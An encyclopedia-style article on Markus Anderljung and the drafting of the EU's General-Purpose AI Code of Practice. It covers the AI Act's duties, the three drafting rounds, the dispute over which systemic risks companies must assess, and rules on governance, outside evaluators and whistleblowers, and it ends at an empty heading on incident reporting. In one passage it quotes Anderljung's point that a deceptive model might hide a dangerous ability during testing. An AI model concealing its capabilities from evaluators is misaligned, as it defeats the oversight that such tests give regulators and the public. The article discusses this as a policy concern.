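# Markus Anderljung and the drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

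## Anderljung's appointment and the task the AI Act set

Markus Anderljung is a Swedish AI policy researcher and Director of Policy and Research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation headquartered in London. Anderljung was one of thirteen independent experts who wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice between September 2024 and July 2025. The code is voluntary and sets out steps that companies developing widely usable AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can take to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689).

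The European Commission announced the experts' names on 30 September 2024, the day the drafting opened with an online meeting. The announcement, which the website IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted, lists Anderljung as a vice-chair of Working Group 4, which covered how AI companies manage risk and govern themselves internally. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group. The other vice-chair was Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Stanford. According to GovAI's profile page, *Markus Anderljung*, Anderljung had earlier advised on Britain's approach to regulating AI while on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office.

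The AI Act does not mention chairs or vice-chairs. It allows independent experts to "support the process" of writing a code, alongside civil society, industry and academia. The AI Office, the Commission unit that ran the drafting and supervises general-purpose AI models, created the posts and asked for volunteers in the summer of 2024. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) gave chairs and vice-chairs almost the same duties. They would turn the comments of hundreds of participants into successive drafts, moderate their group's discussions and meet AI companies in separate workshops. Applicants had to declare their interests and could have none, financial or otherwise, that might affect their impartiality. The work was unpaid, and the AI Office expected it to be weekly, with some intensive stretches, from September 2024 to April 2025.

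Each chair and vice-chair also signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, five years after the code's publication, unless the AI Office approves in writing. Outsiders therefore have no good way to trace a clause to Anderljung or any other drafter.

### The law the code had to fill in

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Typical examples are large models that generate text or images. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. In 2024 the European AI Office counted a model as general-purpose if it had at least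 a billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and was trained on a large amount of data in the usual self-supervised way. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A much smaller group has further duties because its models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A fault that any weak chatbot could have therefore does not qualify. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety,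 public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale through products that build on the model.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the EU AI Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. A machine performing a billion billion of these steps every second would take about four months to reach that number. A provider whose model is over the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model under the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can operate. The Commission must adjust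 the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives the provider of a model in this class four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must record serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

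These duties take up less than a page, and most of the difficult words in them are not defined further. They don't specify, for example, how much testing reflects the state of the art, or when a company has mitigated a risk enough to release the model. Article 55 also contains almost nothing about how a company should organise itself, which was Working Group 4's subject. Of the four duties, only incident reporting appeared by name in the group's brief. The legal basis for the rest of the brief was in other parts of the Act. *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's website, gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of the risk-management policies a provider might put in place. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and is not binding by itself. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, on codes of practice, a code should also cover the "measures, procedures and modalities"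 for assessing and managing systemic risks, in proportion to their severity and probability. The European AI Office derived the group's task from these phrases, which was to detail how companies build risk management into their internal governance.

Article 56 also required the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, which had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules. This gave AI companies a reason to take part, since the Commission's rules would have been mandatory and could well have been more burdensome.

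### What following the code does for a provider

Following the code helps a provider prove that it complies with the EU AI Act, but does not guarantee compliance. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Complying with one grants a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must presume that the provider has met the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

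The Act attaches no such presumption to a code of practice. The Commission could still find that a company had breached Article 55 even if it had kept every commitment in the code. When the code came out, there was no harmonised standard for general-purpose models and the Commission had not asked for one, so no company could rely on the presumption.

Providers that sign the code, or one of its chapters, still gain some advantages. The European Commission promised to focus enforcement on whether these signatories keep to the code, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises for them. It also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. The Commission may also count adherence in a company's favour if it sets a fine. The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua reported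 in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

A provider that does not sign the code has the same duties as one that does, because the code creates no new duties. A non-signatory must instead show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. A large company with its own well-documented safety procedures might manage this without much trouble, though it would have to defend each choice separately, while a signatory could point to an agreed text.

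Article 55 refers to an "approved" code, but the Act as passed in 2024 left some doubt about who approves it. Article 56 had the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code was adequate. It separately allowed the Commission to approve a code by an implementing act, a formal legal decision, and so give it "general validity within the Union". The Commission has treated the adequacy assessment as sufficient, and the AI Office and the Board published favourable assessments on 1 August 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Article 56 now has the Commission make the assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

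### What Anderljung had argued before the appointment

Anderljung had published views on much of Working Group 4's subject before joining it. Those views are poor evidence of who wrote what in the code, because many of the ideas were already widely shared. A survey of 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, which GovAI lists among Anderljung's work, found overwhelming support for many safety and governance practices. The AI Act also already called for evaluating models before release when Anderljung took up the post.

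In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulating "frontier AI", their term for highly capable models that could endanger public safety. Anderljung explained the reasoning that year in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Markus Anderljung on how to regulate cutting-edge AI models*, starting with the unpredictability of training. Developers can forecast fairly well how much better a larger language model will be at predicting the next piece of text, but not which abilities will come with that improvement. Anderljung gave the example of arithmetic, where models of the time repeatedly failed at a type of sum until, at some larger size, they could suddenly do it. A dangerous ability might emerge the same way, and users might discover it only months after release.

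Safeguards on a released model do not reliably prevent misuse, and nobody can recall copies of the model's weights (its learned parameters) once they are circulating. Anderljung concluded that rules that apply only when somebody does harm with a model come too late, and that regulation has to extend to the developer's decisions before release.

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that this was a lot to ask of software, and that governments racing against China might not want it. Anderljung answered that how strange the idea seems depends on what people compare AI to. People expect extensive checks before a new aeroplane flies or a new power plant joins the grid, and Anderljung considers releasing an advanced AI model a bigger decision than either. Rules could also help cautious companies by setting a minimum standard for safety, so that a rival could not gain by skipping tests.

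The aeroplane comparison is a good argument for checking AI models before release but a weaker one for trusting the results, because aviation regulators have long experience of how aircraft fail and evaluators have no similar experience with AI models. Anderljung conceded much of this, saying that a deceptive model would have reason to hide a dangerous ability during a test and that testing whether a model is controllable "seems to be more difficult" than testing what it can do.

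In the same interview Anderljung compared society to people crossing a minefield. The leading developers walk in front and should find the mines before stepping on them, and regulators should then mark the spots for those who follow. Because some developers will evade the rules and computing power will get cheaper, he argued, society also has to disarm some of the mines by building defences against abilities it cannot stop from spreading. His approach was more interventionist than the one the EU enacted. He wanted regulation to stop anyone from developing kinds of models known to be dangerous, and *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed licences for developers. Article 55 requires no licence, and instead has providers assess their own models and answer for the assessments afterwards.

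That arrangement relies heavily on the company's honesty and competence, a problem Anderljung and another group of colleagues addressed in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023). They argued that decisions about training and releasing these models affect all of society and that developers should not make them alone. Yet developers hold nearly all the information. Outsiders who examine the models can give users and policymakers evidence that does not depend on the company's word. The paper set six conditions for this to work, under the acronym ASPIRE: access to the model, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. The conditions depend on each other; for example, an independent auditor without access can only repeat what the company discloses. The AI Act left open whether outsiders must test the models, since Recital 114 refers to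 "internal or independent external testing" and only "as appropriate".

Drafters of a code also have to decide how specific to be. A rule can set an outcome and leave the method to the company, as Article 55 does when it requires "adequate" cybersecurity, or it can prescribe a particular act, such as running a named test before release. Jonas Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues compared the two approaches in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Specific rules tell a company what to do and make violations easy to spot. They also become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking, where a company performs the prescribed step but ignores the danger it was meant to address. Broad principles adapt better to new knowledge, but companies are less sure what the law requires, and regulators need more skill and money to enforce it.

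For these authors, the choice depends on how much the regulator knows. If it is clear which behaviour reduces a risk, the law should require that behaviour. If it is not, the law should state the goal and let companies, who know their own systems best, work out how to reach it. In 2024 they placed most of frontier AI in the second category and recommended starting with principles, with regulators watching closely how companies applied them and hiring the staff to do so. More specific rules could follow as safety practices matured. Principles without a capable regulator come close to self-regulation, so the authors treated building regulatory capacity as urgent.

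Anderljung had also considered whether European rules would matter outside Europe, in a report with Charlotte Siegmann and again in the interview with 80,000 Hours. Training a model is expensive, so a company would rather build one version for the world than several. Strict rules in a large market can therefore become the norm elsewhere, as California's car emission rules did across the United States. Anderljung thought this would "probably" happen with AI, depending on the requirement. One that affects the original training run is likely to spread, but one that a company can meet by adjusting a finished model for European customers may have no effect elsewhere.

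## How the code was drafted and who shaped it

The AI Office planned three rounds of drafting and wanted a finished code by the spring of 2025. In the summer of 2024 it held a public consultation on transparency, copyright, how to identify, assess and reduce systemic risks, and how to keep the code under review. The consultation closed on 18 September with 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off on 30 September. In each round, the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs presented a draft, participants commented on it in writing and in meetings, and the chairs rewrote it.

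The drafts appeared on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, after the legal deadline of 2 May and about three weeks before the duties it covers began to apply.

The early rounds were rushed. Participants had two weeks to comment on the November draft using a form. Communia's copy of the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) shows that the form asked them to rate the text measure by measure. They sent 354 responses, and the chairs presented the next draft three weeks after the deadline. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs explained that they had mostly had time to clarify and add detail, and warned that they might not yet have got to the passages that were unchanged.

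The drafters had more time between December and March, and they documented their work better. They received 336 survey responses and comments from workshops with providers, working-group meetings, and meetings with member states and the European Parliament. The nine drafters of the safety rules divided this material among their three working groups. The result, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), has notes throughout the safety section on what they changed and why.

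The December draft asked companies to estimate when their models would reach each "risk tier", a level of danger that the company defines in advance. Respondents objected that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities, so the drafters narrowed this to forecasts of dangerous capabilities and let companies pool their estimates. They also replaced the fixed six-monthly re-evaluation with more flexible triggers, and dropped the monitoring of retired models, which seemed hard to do once anyone could download the weights. But they added a requirement that companies write at least one scenario for each selected risk, describing how their model could lead to harm.

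The notes credit many of these changes to "stakeholder feedback" but do not identify the stakeholders, so readers cannot tell whether a given change came from an AI company, a university or a charity.

### From one document to three

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had 36 pages of measures and sub-measures, with boxes of questions the drafters had not yet settled. The December draft grew to 66 pages and 21 commitments. Each commitment contained measures, many with key performance indicators meant to show whether a company had done what it promised. One indicator was the percentage of identified risks for which the company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. A company could have met that target with badly chosen levels, the kind of box-ticking that Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues had warned about in *From Principles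 to Rules*.

In March the drafters dropped the indicators. They cut the code to 18 commitments, 2 for all providers and 16 for providers of models with systemic risk, and split the text into four documents. The final code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page calls them "separately authored". The *Safety & Security Chapter* has 10 commitments, down from 16 in the March draft, partly because the drafters merged some.

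The AI Office had originally intended to have one chair coordinate all the working groups, but it never did so, and the split developed as the groups' approaches diverged. Two law professors wrote the copyright rules in dense legal language, while the safety drafters used diagrams and explanatory boxes. The split also meant that a company could sign one chapter and leave out the others.

### What each party could decide

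The AI Office had the most control over the process. It wrote the consultation questions, chose the chairs, set the conditions for taking part, ran the timetable and gave the chairs legal advice. Article 56 lists the public summary of training content among the things a code should cover, but the AI Office kept that subject for itself and wrote the template for the summary in-house. Every provider has to fill in the template, even though the code is voluntary.

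The chairs wrote the code and did not need anyone's agreement to its wording. This is unusual in the EU, where companies or their associations normally draft codes of conduct under data protection law, and European technical standards bodies work by consensus. Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the copyright work, has written that the chairs were free to adopt rules that most participants rejected, and that they did so. The Commission did not always welcome their drafts either. But the code's legal effect depended on companies signing it and on a favourable assessment by the AI Office and the AI Board.

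AI companies had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants mostly met the chairs in four plenary sessions, where only a few people could speak, although the chairs could also meet separately with anyone who asked. By the last round, the chairs had noticed at least the complaints about this imbalance, if not the imbalance itself. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions plans for extra workshops with civil society organisations and with businesses that build on other companies' models. The AI companies' greatest advantage was that only they could sign. A code without signatures would have been a public failure for the Commission, so threatening not to sign gave the companies influence.

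Article 56 gives the European Parliament no role, but the AI Office and the chairs consulted its members in every round. The member states have a formal role through the AI Board, but they had little influence. The Board and its steering group on general-purpose models began work only at the end of 2024, when drafting was well under way, and no national AI authority was operating before the drafting ended. Yet the idea of using codes seems to have come from national governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

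Peukert also found it remarkable that most of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs worked at institutions outside the EU. Three were at Stanford, and others were at Oxford, Cambridge, Montréal, Ottawa and Anderljung's GovAI. Few of the thirteen were lawyers, and most came from computer science or AI governance. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded Britain's AI Security Institute and that Alexander Zacherl joined it very early.

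Schaake and Anderljung worked for employers abroad, but Schaake had sat in the European Parliament and Anderljung is Swedish. The affiliations probably reflect where people with experience of testing and governing advanced models worked in 2024. They do mean that the EU relied heavily on outside institutions to work out the details of its own law.

### The companies' access to the drafters

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), published ten days before the code, was the harshest public criticism of the process. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, an organisation that had campaigned for a stronger code. They alleged that a few large American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They also argued that the Commission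 measured success by signatures, which let companies dilute the rules by threatening not to sign. Meta had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and Nemitz and Oueslati took this as evidence that signatures had little to do with the code's contents.

In their view, the Commission did not need to give way. It could give the code general validity without the companies' signatures, and any company that wanted to sell in Europe would have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

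Peukert has defended the companies' special position by citing Article 56(3), under which the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society, academia and others "may support the process". Peukert adds that the duties fall only on providers, that only they can sign, and that they know their technology best.

This is a good defence of the workshops, which the AI Office had announced before the drafting began. It does not justify showing some companies a draft that other participants could not see, because a right to take part does not include a right to see the text first. It is unclear whether that happened. Nemitz and Oueslati gave no source for the allegation, and the chairs, who would know, have signed a confidentiality declaration.

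The evidence that companies weakened the text is mixed. Peukert believes that the final version already reflected the "red lines" of all the key actors, since otherwise the signing and the official assessment could not have followed within three weeks. His view implies that the companies had real influence, but not that they got most of what they wanted. Between December and March the drafters removed the indicators and shortened the list of risks that every company had to assess, but by July they had partly restored the list. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote before the final text came out, so they could show that companies were pressing for weaker rules but not that the pressure had worked.

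Peukert accepts that accountability was unclear. There was no formal vote, and no single actor controlled all of the drafting, signing and approval. Critics of a clause could blame the chairs, who had taken legal advice from the AI Office, or the AI Office, which had left the writing to independent experts, and the companies could say they had only commented.

### Which risks every company must assess

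The most public dispute was over the list of risks. All four texts name systemic risks that a provider must always assess if its model is in the systemic-risk class. The provider has to work out how each risk could come about, test the model for it and decide how much risk is acceptable. If a risk is missing from the list, a provider may never do this work, so the list largely determines what the safety rules achieve. Working Group 2, not Anderljung's group, was responsible for identifying risks, but all the chairs and vice-chairs presented the drafts jointly.

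The table shows how the main items changed. "Always" means that every such provider has to assess the risk.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Cyber offence | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Loss of control | Always | Always, as "loss of human oversight" | Always | Always |
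| Automated AI research | Always | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Always | Always | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |
| Privacy | May consider | Must consider | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Must consider | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |

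Some items stayed but changed in meaning. In November, manipulation included disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". By July it meant the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers. The July definition is narrower and easier to test, but it leaves out slower, unintended effects on public debate.

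In a box in the December draft, the AI Office suggested that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead of the code, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign the code. The list stayed in the code, but in March the drafters took discrimination off it and moved risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration".

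They said they had removed risks from the list to focus it on those specific to high-impact capabilities, as the AI Act's definition requires, and because they thought other laws dealt better with some of the removed risks. They named the EU's data protection regulation, its Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, and the AI Act's own rules for finished AI systems.

Critics exaggerated slightly when they called the appendix optional. A company still had to assess any other systemic risk it could reasonably foresee, if the risk was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. But it only had to consult the appendix "as appropriate", and it decided for itself what was appropriate. External assessors would then examine only the risks the company had picked.

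The most detailed objection came a week after the draft, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation. CDT pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly mentions fundamental rights, and that the recitals give discrimination and loss of privacy as examples. The serious incidents that providers must report also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. On this view, it would be odd if a company had to report such harm afterwards but did not have to look for it beforehand.

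CDT also argued that rights risks can arise from advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against it. This is evidence that a rights risk can grow as models improve, but smaller models can be prejudiced too, so it does not show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models.

CDT was more convincing on the other laws. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it doesn't cover companies that only develop models. Many products built on a risky model fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, and a business that buys access to a model can't usually redesign it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, compared this to car safety, where regulators set standards for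 an engine instead of separately certifying each vehicle that uses it. These are good reasons to want rights risks in the code, but they don't settle what "systemic risk" means in the Act, because gaps in other laws don't change the Act's definition.

Later in March, sixteen organisations and individuals wrote to the Commission in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They rejected the argument that the shorter list made compliance easier because many companies already used similar safety frameworks. They wrote that only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. They also feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code" in order to win signatures. According to the letter, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act and representatives of Spain's former Council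 presidency had told the Commission that the narrow reading was wrong.

Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the March draft would "enshrine two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". It worried about the consequences for smaller organisations.

The wording of the Act largely supported the drafters. Its definition mentions fundamental rights only as one of the things that a risk specific to high-impact capabilities might damage, so an effect on rights is not enough by itself. The negotiators' memories of what they intended are relevant, but the definition they wrote is not based on reach or harm alone. The critics were right, however, that some risks to fundamental rights should qualify under the definition, and a list that hardly prompted companies to look for them did not fit it well.

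The July text reflects both positions. Four risks are always on a company's list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company must also list other risks its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It then analyses the risks on its list and identifies which are systemic. The drafters also added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk companies should take into account.

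The critics thus won a requirement that companies look into risks such as discrimination. But a risk qualifies only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, and a company may conclude that discrimination is not. If discrimination does qualify, the company has more freedom in setting limits than it has for the four named risks, which always require measurable tiers.

The drafters, including Anderljung, did not change their minds about the definition. In a joint statement on the day of publication, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the definition's "core component". They wanted the Commission to make clear in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks specific to those capabilities.

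## The rules on company governance, reporting and outside checks

The *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to go through the same cycle for every model with systemic risk. The company identifies and analyses the model's risks, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable, using its own criteria and leaving a margin for error. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again, and it may not go ahead until it finds the risks acceptable. The company must complete the full cycle before release and again after important changes. Between full cycles, it need only run lighter tests, which can be automated.

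The cover of the official PDF, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lists the nine drafters by working group, but the text does not credit any clause to a group. The only evidence of what Working Group 4 wrote is its title and the layout of the drafts, which put the governance rules together. These suggest that the group dealt mainly with the documents a company must write, how it divides responsibility internally, and what it must tell the authorities and the public. The drafts also put outside assessment and whistleblowing among the governance rules.

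### What a company has to produce

| What the company produces | Who receives it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Framework (Commitment 1) | AI Office, without redactions | Within five business days of final internal approval |
| Model Report (Commitment 7) | AI Office, with redactions only where national security law requires them | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later on certain conditions |
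| Division of responsibilities (Commitment 8) | AI Office, as part of the Framework | With the Framework |
| Serious incident reports (Commitment 9) | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days, updates at least every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Detailed records (Commitment 10) | AI Office | On request, for at least ten years after release |
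| Summaries of the Framework and Model Reports (Commitment 10) | The public, where necessary | No deadline |

The Framework is the company's standing policy for all its models in the systemic-risk class. In it the company explains when it tests a model during development, how it defines its risk tiers, and which safeguards it would need at each tier. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explains whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in this class, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. At least once a year after that, it reviews whether the Framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it. The review must cover any lapses and the reasons for them.

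A Model Report usually covers a single model. The company describes how it built the model, how it expects people to use it, and its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. In the most important part, the company justifies in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include its test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can check whether a low score reflects a harmless model or a badly designed test. Finally, the company outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

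The AI Office may not receive this report until the day of release. A company can send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly supplies an interim report with its main justification. The code therefore leaves the release decision to the company, and the AI Office usually gets the evidence to question that decision too late to influence it.

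A company must update the Model Report if it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or when the model gets new tools. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. In early 2025, industry had argued that updates should be required only when a model's risks changed in a major way. The final text keeps a fixed interval but allows exceptions, for instance when the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month.

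Commitment 8 covers who inside the company answers for all this, and it divides the work into four responsibilities:

- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or a similar independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership.** The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring.** Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps and checks them, and must not also run research or products.
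- **Assurance.** Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

Banks have long organised risk management in much the same way, so that the people who gain from taking a risk are not the only ones who judge it. An AI company must define clear responsibilities at every level in a way that suits its structure. It does not have to copy the arrangement exactly, but a company that follows it in full is presumed to have met this requirement. This mix of a broad principle and an optional specific rule falls between the two approaches that Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues had compared in *From Principles to Rules*. Management must also ensure that the people given these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

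The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU Publications Office released on 28 October 2026, explains how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the rules, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The catalogue lists the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, as the author and names no individuals, so it does not show whether Anderljung or any other drafter was involved.

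### Outside evaluators

Companies complained during the drafting that parts of the code went far beyond what they already did. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) compared the March draft with existing practice by searching for passages relevant to each measure in its safety section. They searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The documents included safety frameworks and the reports companies publish with new models. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

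This suggests that much of the draft built on things companies had already said they would do. It doesn't show that they did them, and Stelling and colleagues did not try to judge compliance. A passage can also be relevant to a measure without meeting it in full. The result is compatible with the companies' complaint, which was about particular measures, especially those that let outsiders examine a model.

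Under the November 2024 draft, companies would enable independent experts to assess their models before and after release, where appropriate. The December draft gave more detail on what evaluators should get on request, including enough time, engineering support and computing power, and access without tight restrictions. Industry objected that companies normally gave access to a few selected testers under strict security and confidentiality rules. It wanted the code to accept other kinds of scrutiny after release, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults). In March the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) nevertheless made outside assessment a separate commitment, with an exemption for models that were sufficiently safe.

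Signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before release, unless one of two exemptions applies. The drafters moved this rule to an appendix in July, but it is still compulsory.

One exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk cycle. A model that was already on the market when the code came out can also be the reference, provided the company knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The exemption probably makes little difference for the most advanced models, which tend to beat their predecessors on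 benchmarks. It mostly saves companies from commissioning new tests for smaller or older designs.

The other exemption is for a company that searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then count the lack of outside tests as an extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Good evaluators are scarce, so the drafters had a reason to include this exemption. But the company writes the call and sets the terms, and unattractive terms could put off qualified evaluators and leave the company exempt. The code limits this risk by requiring adequate access and resources for evaluators, and it suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

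Anderljung and colleagues had argued for compulsory outside testing in 2023 because outsiders must otherwise rely on what the company tells them. The final text also provides for testing after release. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Companies may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules, and they normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

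An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. This is hard to apply when the company pays for the evaluation. On 15 July 2026 the AI Office presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The experts suggested clarifications to the system and criteria for scoring financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office published its response on 21 October but said its views could change. Even the AI Office and its own outside evaluators struggled in 2026 to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

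### Whistleblowers and the public

Whistleblower protections became weaker during the drafting. Both 2024 drafts asked companies to protect people who reported concerns, and the November draft also asked for internal reporting channels. In March 2025 the drafters narrowed this to a commitment not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office or national authorities about systemic risks. Companies would also have had to remind workers every year of any AI Office mailbox for such reports.

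By July, non-retaliation had gone from a separate commitment to the last of seven examples of a healthy risk culture under Commitment 8. Signatories have to promote a healthy risk culture, but they do not have to show every example. Dismissing a whistleblower would be strong evidence that a company had failed to promote such a culture, but it would no longer be a plain breach of a commitment.

Companies can fairly reply that the law already covers this. The EU's Whistleblower Directive bans retaliation against people who report certain breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. The code leaves those protections intact. Campaigners for a stronger rule can answer that a worker may see a serious danger where no law has been broken, or may be unable to tell whether one has, which is quite likely when the law is as general as Article 55. The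 drafters thought the existing protections were limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel.

The duty to publish also became more conditional. Under the November draft, companies would publish their safety frameworks and reports, with redactions where necessary. Under the March draft, they would publish information relevant to public understanding of systemic risks, where this was needed to assess or reduce those risks. The July text keeps that condition and calls only for summaries, from which a company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A company need not publish a summary of the Model Report if the model is similarly safe or safer.

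Some secrecy is justified, and the company can already remove details that could help an attacker or a competitor, such as a detailed account of a model's weak points. It's therefore hard to see why the company should have to publish a summary only if it first decides that publication is necessary.

Some critics want companies to reveal more of their reasoning. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that a safety claim depends on judgements about what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and argues that companies do not have to disclose these as decisions. This is largely true of what the public sees, but too strong for the AI Office, because signatories must explain in the Model Report how they decided to go ahead and keep a record of their key decisions in case the Office asks for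 it.

The information the AI Office gets from companies can be hard to use. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from Anderljung's employer, GovAI, finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they test for biological risks and report the results. More than a year after the code came out, they still used different methods, points of comparison and formats, so the AI Office could not readily tell whether one company's model was more dangerous than another's. It also had little insight into what companies did when a test turned up something worrying.

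### Incident reporting and the Hugging Face breach

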